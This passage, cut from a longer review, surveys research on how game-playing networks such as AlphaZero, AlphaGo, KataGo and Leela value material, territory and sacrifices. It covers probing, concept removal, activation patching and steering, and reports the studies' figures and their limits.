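where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's activations t moves into the chosen line and a rejected one. The vector stands for something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Most such vectors were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier checkpoint that seldom chose the final network's move in positions of that type. After training on some of these positions, the checkpoint had to improve on others it had not seen. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from human games could describe them as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could. They had also checked the method on known themes. When they shifted the network's activations slightly in the direction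 of a theme, its policy output solved more puzzles of that type, so the vectors can affect AlphaZero's choice of move.

Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The published results are anonymized.

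| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined share of correct answers, meaning those that matched AlphaZero's move, rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so the players may have improved partly because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the study a proof of concept.

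One of the puzzles bears directly on material. The grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn one step to h6, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour makes a later queen sacrifice possible. White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, nine points for six, and continues to develop. White stands better despite being three points down, because the pawn's move to h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

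Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. In one puzzle White was a pawn down, and instead of trying to win it back, AlphaZero slowly advanced its pawns on the king's side, because Black's pieces were passive and could do nothing in the meantime. The grandmaster found the first move but missed some of the follow-up. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmaster tried another puzzle on the same concept and rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could reply by trying to keep the extra material. AlphaZero analysed the position further and found that this reply left a black rook badly placed.

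Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do. Their examples support this for certain positions but can't show that it holds on average. They kept only ideas that AlphaZero learned late and that human games capture poorly. Among expert players, such a selection is likely to over-represent ideas that break the usual rules about material.

### Abandoned or repriced

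McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's material term strongly predicted AlphaZero's value output, and that the plain material difference between the sides became easier to decode from deeper layers. If AlphaZero had stopped using material, the term should have lost its weight in the value regression, and the late layers should have held little trace of the difference. The evidence better fits the view that a piece keeps roughly its conventional worth on average, but that its worth in a given position depends on matters such as whether the opponent can take it or whether an attack will succeed.

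It is less clear how much of the adjustment to material values happens in the network and how much in search. The errors over capturable queens show that the network makes some of it, but only for immediate captures. Long-term sacrifices appear in Kramnik's games and in the grandmasters' puzzles, where AlphaZero was using search. A direct test would compare the network's value outputs, without search, for pairs of positions such as the queen sacrifice with the black pawn on h6 and with the pawn still on its starting square. If the two values differed sharply, the network itself would have learned when a queen is worth giving up.

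## Go: territory, score margin and the chance of winning

The studies of chess networks could use Stockfish's formula as a yardstick because it was itself a strong evaluation, but Go never had a comparable formula. A chess piece keeps much of its worth wherever it stands, so counting pieces gives a reasonable first estimate. The worth of a Go stone depends on whether its group survives, and a single move elsewhere can decide that. If 20 white stones enclose 10 empty points and the group lives, White scores 30 points there. If Black captures the group, Black can score those 30 points instead, a swing of 60. A formula for territory must therefore predict which groups will live before counting points. Influence is even harder to measure, and DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* states that nobody can measure it exactly.

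The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo avoided the need for a good evaluation formula by playing out many quick, partly random games from each position and counting how often each side won. Because researchers had no such formula to use as a benchmark, they have compared learned evaluations with the concepts players use and with the score margin, which the rules define exactly in the final position.

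### Winning by half a point

AlphaGo's value network estimated the chance of winning. DeepMind trained it to predict the winners of self-play games, so a win by half a point counted the same as a win by 50. Okun, who covered the program's 2017 match against Ke Jie, reported that the version used there had learned entirely from games between earlier versions.

Suppose White is about eight points ahead and can either defend a weak group or enclose more territory:

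| Move | Chance of winning | Margin if White wins | Margin if White loses | Expected margin | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | 99% | +2.5 | −5.5 | +2.4 | 0.98 |
| Enclose | 95% | +12.5 | −19.5 | +10.9 | 0.90 |

Defending costs White 8.5 points of expected margin, but a program trained only on wins and losses chooses it because it wins more often.

Such a program still has a reason to consider the score, since a bigger lead is harder to lose. In a simple model, the rest of the game adds a random amount to White's lead, normally distributed with mean zero. Early on, the standard deviation of that amount might be 10 points, so raising the lead from 2.5 to 12.5 points would raise the chance of winning from 60% to 89%. Near the end, the standard deviation might be 1 point, and the same increase would raise the chance from 99.4% to almost 100%. An accurate value function therefore gives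 the margin a large weight while the result is in doubt and almost none once it is nearly certain.

The best-known example is the first game of the match in Wuzhen, China, on 23 May 2017. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to AlphaGo by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, explaining afterwards that the program maximises its probability of winning, not its margin, and takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk".

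Garlock (2017), in *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match*, reported that the professional commentator Michael Redmond thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on. The Go programmer Anders Kierulf thought Ke never had a real chance. A half-point result could also come from a close game, but both judgements fit a program that gave back points it didn't need.

Avoiding risk explains only some slack moves. When several moves are nearly certain to win, their values are almost equal, so small errors in the estimates can determine which one the program plays. It may then choose a move that loses points without making the win any safer.

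Every game in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo won 4–1, ended in resignation, so there were no final margins. *Challenge Match*, by Fan, Gu and Zhou, gives AlphaGo's estimates of its chance of winning the fifth game, in which it played White. At move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that killed one of its own groups. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo, called the choice foolish by the human standard of seeking the best move, yet he found that the estimated chance of winning had barely changed. White's next move, at the bottom of the board, would have failed earlier but now worked because of the dead stones. The estimate was above 70% by move 68 and 84% by move 90. AlphaGo then declined to protect its territory in the centre and, after some exchanges at the bottom, played a solid one-space jump, which leaves one empty point between the new stone and another of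 the same colour. It stayed slightly ahead on points until Lee resigned at move 280.

These estimates come from AlphaGo itself, so their steadiness doesn't prove that losing the group was harmless, and Fan thought the program may have missed a chance to finish the game early. But they do show that AlphaGo's evaluation hardly changed when it lost the group, even though the loss alarmed professionals. Both the search and the value network contributed to the estimates, so they are better evidence about the value function than the half-point win, but still indirect.

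People also give up points for safety. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) observes that strong players of many strategy games choose simple moves when winning and complicated ones when losing. AlphaGo applied the same principle more consistently, even in positions where a professional would still have defended every point.

### How KataGo brings back the score

The chance of winning is of limited use to someone studying a game. Gao, Zhang and Li (2022) note in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* that it fluctuates dramatically when the score is close. A one-point mistake can turn a sure win into a sure loss, while a ten-point mistake by a player who is 40 points ahead barely changes the chance of winning.

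Wu's open-source program KataGo learns from self-play much as AlphaZero did, but it also uses the score. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero's method, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

Besides the winner, KataGo's network predicts who will own each point of the board in the final position and how likely each final margin is. For ownership, training adds this term to the loss:

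−(1.5 / b²) Σ o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

The sum runs over every point l and both players p, and b is the width of the board. The target o is 1 if player p ends up owning the point, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it, and ô is the network's prediction. Two other terms train the network to predict the margin. One rewards it for giving a high probability to the exact result, and the other penalises it more the further its predictions are from that result. Wu set the weights of all these terms by rough guesses, aiming for an effect on training 10% to 40% as large as that of the main terms.

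Wu explains that predicting ownership helps the network assign credit. If Black loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result shows only that Black lost, and the network needs many games to learn which part of the board caused the loss. The ownership target shows the mistake directly, because the predictions are wrong in that corner and roughly right elsewhere. A full-sized board provides 361 such targets, compared with one from the result. KataGo plays its training games to the end instead of resigning so that it can record who owned each point.

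The network also receives some human-designed features. They mark stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder (a chase in which every move threatens capture), and areas that stay safe however many moves in a row the opponent makes there, which are a strict form of territory.

Wu measured the effects by removing one component at a time and training for about two days:

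| Removed | Elo rating | Training time needed, relative to the full program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Human features and two minor rules for ending games | 1168 | 1.55 |

Without the ownership and score targets, KataGo needed 65% more training to reach the same strength. This was the largest effect among the six components Wu tested, and it lasted to the end of runs that had already reached roughly professional level.

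A material target in chess would probably help less, because final material, unlike final ownership in Go, doesn't determine who won.

### Predicting the score and being rewarded for it

If KataGo only learned to predict territory and score, it would still defend in the example with the weak group. It would predict a win by 2.4 points after defending and by 10.9 after enclosing, but it would defend because that gives it a 0.98 chance of winning, compared with 0.90 for enclosing. Learning to predict a proxy changes what the network represents, and perhaps how accurately it estimates the chance of winning, but does not make the program pursue the proxy.

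KataGo does have such a reason, because its search maximises the sum of two quantities. The first is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second depends on the final margin x:

u_score(x) = c · (2/π) arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here c sets how much the score matters, b is again the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins. Wu used c = 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 after that. The arctangent is nearly linear close to x₀ and flattens far from it. KataGo therefore favors likely, modest gains over the predicted margin, and a small chance of an enormous gain or loss has little effect. At c = 0.4 the score term lies between −0.4 and +0.4, so no number of points can make a certain loss better than a certain win.

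It can, however, change which winning move looks best. With x₀ = 8 and c = 0.4, and treating the possible margins in the example as known exactly, the totals are:

| Move | Win/loss term | Score term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.91 |
| Enclose | 0.90 | +0.04 | 0.94 |

KataGo now encloses territory, which lowers its chance of winning by four percentage points but gains 8.5 more points on average. Near the expected score, one extra point is worth about 0.7 percentage points of winning chance. A point is worth less when the outcome is uncertain, because the search averages over the predicted spread of margins. With a standard deviation of 19 points, it is worth about 0.4 percentage points.

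Wu gives practical reasons for the score term. It makes KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games, where one side starts with extra stones, and it provides a signal when the winner is no longer in doubt. Wu did not test the term separately. The term relies on the network's score predictions, so removing the score targets may also have disabled it, in which case part of the 65% could be due to the term itself.

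The score term can change the best move because, unlike potential-based shaping, it does not vanish in the final position. The policy output learns from the search's choices, so it also comes to reflect the preference for points. The output that predicts the winner still learns only from wins and losses, though the games now come from a program that sometimes gives up safety for points. Ten extra points can therefore count for more in KataGo's choice of move than in its estimated chance of winning.

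### Go vocabulary in policy networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used players' comments to look for human concepts inside Go networks. They collected 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed move by move for the Go Teaching Ladder, a service that ran from 1994 to 2016. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards contained 458,182 comments. For each position, the researchers recorded which of 30 common Go terms the comment used. They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board itself.

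They then trained linear probes on every layer of two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, had learned from self-play. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a position with the concept above a position without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
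| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall (a row of stones) | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Eye (an empty point that a group surrounds) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut (a move that separates two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Point (a place on the board, or the score) | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Probes found the rule-based patterns much more easily than they predicted the words in comments, with averages of 0.96 and 0.98 for the patterns and 0.68 and 0.70 for the words. They did best on the patterns in the early layers and on the words in the later layers. The word "eye" is harder to predict than an eye on the board because reviewers mention eyes only when they matter. The later layers therefore seem to carry information about which features are important in a position. In AlphaZero's chess network, by contrast, Stockfish's material term faded from the later layers.

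Some of the high scores may simply reflect the stage of the game. "Fuseki", the word for the opening, scored about 0.85, and a probe could predict it by recognising that the board is nearly empty. Pincers are also most common early in the game. Tomlin and colleagues found the Go terms significantly easier to predict than 60 ordinary words, but one of the ordinary words, "opponents", still reached 0.85 and 0.89.

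Tomlin and colleagues studied how networks choose moves, so their results give little direct evidence about the value of territory or influence. They did not try to define influence by a rule. In ELF OpenGo, the value output shares most of its layers with the policy output and could use the same information, but the probes don't show whether it does.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) found a different arrangement in an AlphaZero-style network that plays Hex, a game in which players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Probes worked best in the final layers for patterns that win immediately, and in the middle layers for patterns that bring an advantage later. During training, the program could use the patterns with search before it could use them through its policy output alone.

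### Stone patterns in a value network

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) examined KataGo's value output without search. They converted White's estimated chance of winning, p, into an advantage score v = log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero in an even game. In each position they chose five white and five black stones and evaluated all 1,024 boards made by keeping or removing each of the ten.

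The effect of a set of stones S, beyond the effects of its smaller subsets, is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones in each set, and v(T) is the advantage when only the stones in T remain out of those ten. For example, let White's advantage be 0.2 with neither of two stones, 0.5 with the first alone, 0.4 with the second alone and 1.3 with both. Together they add 1.3 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 beyond their separate effects. The researchers used a related formula for effects that need only one of several stones. They found that most combinations had almost no effect, so 100 to 250 patterns were usually enough to reproduce the network's evaluation.

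White's average advantage levelled off when one colour had many more stones than the other, which made the decomposition produce complicated patterns of many stones. To get simple patterns, the researchers subtracted an adjustment for each difference in stone count. Stone count is the closest equivalent in Go to material in chess, so the patterns mainly describe how the arrangement of stones matters after accounting for the difference in their numbers.

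With guidance from professional players, the team marked 50 groups of stones that recurred in these patterns and calculated how much each contributed to White's advantage. Some results matched the professionals' judgement. In one position, adding a white stone to a pattern lowered its contribution, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other results puzzled them. One pattern of four stones contributed +1.34 for White, but replacing one of the stones with another changed this to −1.71. In an otherwise even game, these values would correspond to White having a 79% and a 15% chance of winning, respectively.

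Such disagreements might reveal knowledge that people lack, but they could also be artifacts of the method. Removing stones creates positions that rarely occur in real games, and networks can misjudge unfamiliar positions. Specially trained opponents have exploited this weakness to defeat KataGo. The professionals also co-wrote the paper, so their agreement is not an independent check. Even so, the study examines the value function directly, and it suggests that a stone's worth depends heavily on the stones around it.

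### Influence, territory and corner sequences

Players learn much of their judgement about influence through joseki, standard corner sequences that they regard as fair to both sides. In many joseki, one player takes the corner and the other gets a wall facing the centre. Players who call that result even are treating the wall's influence as worth about as much as the corner territory.

The corner sequence that changed most begins with an invasion at the 3-3 point, three lines in from each edge, beneath an opponent's stone. The invasion secures the corner at once, but teachers had long considered it a mistake in the opening because the textbook continuation gives the opponent too much influence. In *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017), the professional player Xu Ying recalled that teachers never allowed an early 3-3 move. AlphaGo invaded early and left out the last exchanges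 of the textbook sequence. This made its corner slightly less secure but also left the opponent with a weaker wall, so AlphaGo could favor the early invasion without valuing influence less than people did.

Other examples from DeepMind point in both directions:

- In one game AlphaGo had little secure territory while its opponent held three corners, yet its influence reached across the whole board. It even strengthened the opponent's position in order to increase that influence.
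- In another it played six stones along the second line for only four points of territory. A Go saying holds that the second line brings only defeat, because it gives the opponent so much influence, but AlphaGo later wore that influence down and won.
- In a complicated joseki known as the Magic Sword, it often let the opponent build a powerful wall in exchange for territory. The wall could become a target if the opponent didn't spend a move reinforcing it.

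DeepMind credits the value network with this flexible judgement of influence. The games record only AlphaGo's moves, which also depended on search and a policy network originally trained on human games. They are good evidence that AlphaGo's play did not give influence a fixed value, but weaker evidence about which part of the program was responsible.

DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without any human games, discovered several standard human joseki by itself and eventually preferred variations that had been unknown to players. Human sequences were therefore a stage in its learning, much as conventional chess knowledge was for AlphaZero. But this is a record of moves, and a sequence can drop out because the program finds a better reply for one side, even if its evaluation of walls and corners stays the same.

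### How professionals changed their play

Ke Jie had already adopted some of AlphaGo's ideas before he played against it. In the first game, he placed his second stone on the 3-3 point of an empty corner. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, called this move rare among players but a favourite of the program.

Gao and colleagues used KataGo to analyse 98,525 professional games from 1950 to 2021. After 2016, players' moves matched KataGo's recommendations much more often, especially in the first 50 moves, which are the easiest to memorise. Their average loss per move also fell, in both winning chances and points. Because KataGo supplied both the recommendations and the measure of quality, a player who imitated it would have appeared to improve on both measures.

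In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to the balance between secure territory and open possibilities. They used KataGo to predict who would own each point, added a stone at a random empty point, and recorded how the predictions changed. After repeating this several times, they linked nearby groups and contested areas whose predicted ownership changed together. Their measure of "tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. Two areas joined by a link of strength 0.5 have a tension of 0.5, and three areas with such a link between each pair have a tension of 1. When tension is high, a move in one place can affect many others.

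In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly steady until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Better play alone doesn't explain the rise, since among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI to leave more of the board unresolved. This means waiting to secure some territory, which fits the decline of the old rules about settling corners.

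The increase began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, which complicates this explanation, because programs such as Crazy Stone were improving then but were still well below professional strength. Cerioli and colleagues treat those programs as an early influence, but we can't separate their effect from other changes in professional Go from the dates alone. The sharper rise after 2016 is easier to attribute to AI, because professionals' openings became more like KataGo's in the same years.

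## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Researchers train a probe after the network is finished, so the network may not use the information the probe finds. If a probe can recover the material difference from a late layer, that layer contains the difference in a simple form, but the value output might be the same if that information were removed.

A probe can find a concept that the network does not use. AlphaZero's input marks the square of every pawn, so the number of pawns on dark squares is a weighted sum of the input. A linear probe could read this number before the network was trained, even though the number alone is almost useless for predicting who will win.

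A probe can also miss a concept that the network uses. Suppose a layer has two activations, each either 0 or 1, and White has a queen exactly when they differ. Later layers can compute whether they differ and raise White's value accordingly. But no weighted sum of the two activations separates the cases, and if all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe is right at most 75% of the time.

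Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, produced this second mistake in a network whose contents they could check. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to reduce the 768 numbers describing a chess position to 32. All its information about White's queen had to pass through those 32 numbers, from which it rebuilt the position with 99.7% accuracy. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became less accurate at detecting whether White had a queen, but the rebuilt position showed no such loss. A small neural network used as a probe followed the true trend much better. The falling scores for Stockfish's material term in AlphaZero's late layers could have the same cause.

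### Removing concepts from Stockfish's training data

Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether probe accuracy indicates a concept's importance, using playing strength as a measure of importance that did not depend on probes. Working with Stockfish 15.1 and a training set generated by Leela, they removed every position that showed a given concept, which was never more than 14% of the data, and trained a new network on the rest. Each new network then played 9,000 games, with search, against a network trained on the full set.

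| Concept | Positions removed from training | Score against the regular network | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair | Only one side has two bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair | Only one side has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair | Only one side has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | Each side has one bishop, on different colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
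| Five dark-square pawns | Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson made up the last concept because they expected it to be irrelevant, and its loss is indistinguishable from zero. The order of the other concepts agrees with chess books, which rate a pair of bishops far above a pair of knights.

They then probed the network's second layer for each concept, using a million positions from games on the chess site Lichess. They compared a linear probe, a set of decision trees and a small neural network. All three detected the queen advantage most accurately and the dark-square pawns least accurately. Accuracy was nearly identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, even though the bishop pair mattered about twice as much.

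The next table gives the correlation between the Elo losses and three probe measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measurement rises exactly in step with importance.

| Measurement | Linear probe | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the regular network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy minus that on an untrained network | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy minus that on the network trained without the concept | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

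With only six concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the bottom row's correlation does. Pálsson and Björnsson also predicted each concept's Elo loss from the results for the other five. Using the linear probe's plain accuracy, they were off by 9.6 points on average. Guessing the mean loss of the other five concepts would have given an error of 10.2, so plain accuracy was almost useless. Using the neural probe and the bottom row's measurement, the error fell to 3.7.

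That better measurement requires retraining the network, which takes a lot of computation and changes what is measured. The network that never saw a one-sided queen advantage still valued a queen at only about half a pawn less than the regular network did. It presumably learned the queen's worth from other positions, such as those with two queens against one or with a queen about to fall. The loss of 31.6 Elo therefore measures what the missing positions would have taught, and a Stockfish that ignored queens would lose far more. The removed positions may also have taught the network other things, as Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge, and they checked the retrained networks' piece values for unexpected damage. The network trained without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop, as expected, but the one trained without the knight pair overvalued the second knight.

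### Control tasks and the game of Hex

A neural network did best as a probe in these experiments, but a powerful probe may work out the concept by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Alongside the real task, the researcher trains the probe on a control task with random answers. If the real task is to name each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a part of speech at random, and the probe has to learn the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

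selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For example, a probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 40% on the control has a selectivity of 50 points. One with 92% and 85% has a selectivity of only 7, and may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes with similar accuracy on parts of speech. Their result favours simple probes, which reduce the risk of crediting the network with something the probe learned, while Pálsson and Björnsson's favours complex ones, which reduce the risk of missing something the network represents.

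Control tasks rest on the assumption that the network's activations contain nothing that helps with the random answers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probing method scored 74% on random parts of speech, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by this measure, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. Activations that identify a word make any fixed label for that word easier to learn, so a high control score need not be due to the probe. Random labels are also less practical as a control in chess because, while words recur, most positions after the opening are new. No probe could predict random labels for positions it had not seen, so the control would reveal little about the probe's capacity.

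Lovering and colleagues used a control that suits board games in their study of Hex. They probed for nine patterns that players teach to beginners. One is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the pieces connect. As the control, the researchers made a scrambled copy of every board by moving the contents of each cell elsewhere in a consistent way, which kept the information but left no meaningful Hex pattern. They subtracted the accuracy of probes trained on scrambled boards from that of probes trained on real ones. Two edge patterns got low scores because probes could detect them easily on scrambled boards too.

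Even a selective probe can't show whether the program acts on a concept, so Lovering's team also tested its behaviour. For each pattern that helps the player who has it, they built 100 boards on which the program would win if it made the expected replies and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, the program could use all of these patterns to win.

Across 21 checkpoints, the probes, like the policy output, began to improve only after the program with search had begun to pass the tests. Search apparently found what worked, and the network learned it by imitating search. So even when a probe finds no sign of a concept early in training, the whole program may still be able to act on it. The exact timing is less certain, since the researchers dated each start by a 5% improvement over the baseline, and behaviour and probes both levelled off near the end of training.

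They also tested dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. People learn not to waste moves there, but the fully trained program still played there in about a quarter of the tests, and probes detected dead cells less well than most other patterns. A wasted move does no harm if the game is already decided. This resembles AlphaZero's needless losses of its own queens in winning positions. When the result doesn't depend on a human rule, training does little to make the program follow it.

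Passing a behavioural test isn't conclusive either. All the winning boards required the program to stop an opponent who was about to win, so it might have passed without recognising the particular pattern. Lovering and colleagues also did not test whether altering the network's internal signals would change its moves.

### Deleting a concept from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did make such a change, in the language model BERT, which predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe for a concept, deleted the direction it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. For a single direction w of length 1, deletion turns the activations h into

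h′ = h − (w·h)w,

which leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. The rest of the network then runs on h′, and any change in its output suggests that it was using what the researchers deleted.

Probes could identify a word's broad part of speech 92% of the time. Deleting that information reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%. Probes could also tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, but deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across six such concepts, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with how much accuracy BERT lost after deletion.

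In chess, the main danger is deleting too much. A late layer might hold only one number, White's chance of winning, with no separate material count. A probe could still predict material fairly well from that number, because the side with more material usually wins. Deleting what the probe found would then ruin the value output, making it look as though the network had relied on material. Elazar and colleagues guard against this by supplying the true answers for the deleted concept and retraining the last part of the network to use them. If performance doesn't recover, the deletion removed something else as well. This happened with their most detailed grammatical concept, the role each word plays in its sentence. Deleting it cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%, and supplying the true roles brought it back only to 74%.

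Deletion can also remove too little. The method erases only what a linear probe can find, and Pálsson and Björnsson note that later layers can recover some of the erased information. A chess network still holds the location of every piece, so a later layer could count the pieces again.

### Activation patching and look-ahead in Leela

Activation patching replaces part of the network's activity instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on one position and saves its activations, then runs it on a slightly different position and copies in a few of the saved activations. If the output changes sharply, it depends on information in those activations.

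In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied this to the policy output of a Leela transformer with search turned off. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could patch one square at a time. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives mate on h4.

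The second position should differ from the first in only a few ways, because otherwise almost every activation would change and the test would be uninformative. Jenner and colleagues made small random changes, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. These changes isolate whatever Leela computes about the position that the weaker network doesn't.

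In the middle layers, the network's choice depended heavily on the square where the player's second move would land, h4 in the example. Patching that square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, gave an average drop of only 0.55. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried information from the second move's destination to the first's. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the player's second move 92% of the time, and these interventions show that the network uses such information. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*,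 extended this work and found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and alternative lines of play, though its look-ahead depends strongly on the position.

These results are relevant to material because many of the puzzles involve sacrifices. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square the player moved to, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were stronger in those puzzles. So Leela's network can select a sacrifice because of what follows, before any search begins. The clearest evidence that AlphaZero's network predicts changes in material concerned a queen that the opponent could take immediately.

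However, patching has not isolated material itself. If the two positions have equal material, patching cannot show whether the network uses the material balance. If one position lacks a knight, the patch may carry over information about the missing material, but also about the lost threats and the king's weaker defence.

### Sacrifices that the final layer rejects

Leela's network can find a sacrifice and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would output if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which some earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Jenner's tests showed similar but somewhat smaller effects on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working.

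Many of the rejected moves give up material. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solved. The researchers counted a sacrifice whenever the player's material balance fell below its starting level during the solution. In the larger collection of forgotten puzzles, 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network preferred a quiet move.

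Sandmann and colleagues attribute the rejections to a learned preference for safe play, and their definition of safe play includes preserving material and avoiding sacrifices. To test the explanation, they steered the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They built the vectors from Stockfish 8's terms. For each term c, they measured the network's preference as

Σ π(m) Δc(m),

where π(m) is the probability of move m and Δc(m) is the change in the term if the network plays it. A steering vector points in the direction that raises or lowers this sum. The best one made the network care less about reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, and it recovered 72% of the forgotten ones. Random vectors did much less.

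The researchers also tried vectors for Stockfish's other terms, including material. They chose the best vector on half of the puzzles and tested it on the rest, and in all 200 repetitions the best vector was one for threats or king safety. Stockfish's threats term covers undefended pieces, so a player who offers a piece increases the opponent's threats before losing any material. A network that gives less weight to threats is therefore more likely to leave its pieces where the opponent can take them. The steering results are consistent with a network that avoids putting material at risk, but they don't show that it gives danger more weight than material, or that it avoids the risk because it counts material.

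The same study also read the network's value output before and after the winning move, without search. AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish lacked this comparison.

| Average estimated chance of winning | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the winning move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| After the winning move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's top move. The policy output favoured another move over the sacrifice, but the value output usually identified the position as good after the sacrifice was played. The value output's low estimate before the sacrifice is consistent with this, because it predicts results under Leela's own play, and the policy gave the winning move an average probability of only 17%.

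This is the best evidence so far that a value output can evaluate a sacrifice correctly by itself, but the sacrificed piece is often still on the board after the first move, so the material count may not have changed yet. The researchers also kept only forgotten puzzles in which the network would find the rest of the solution, which favours positions it already handles well.

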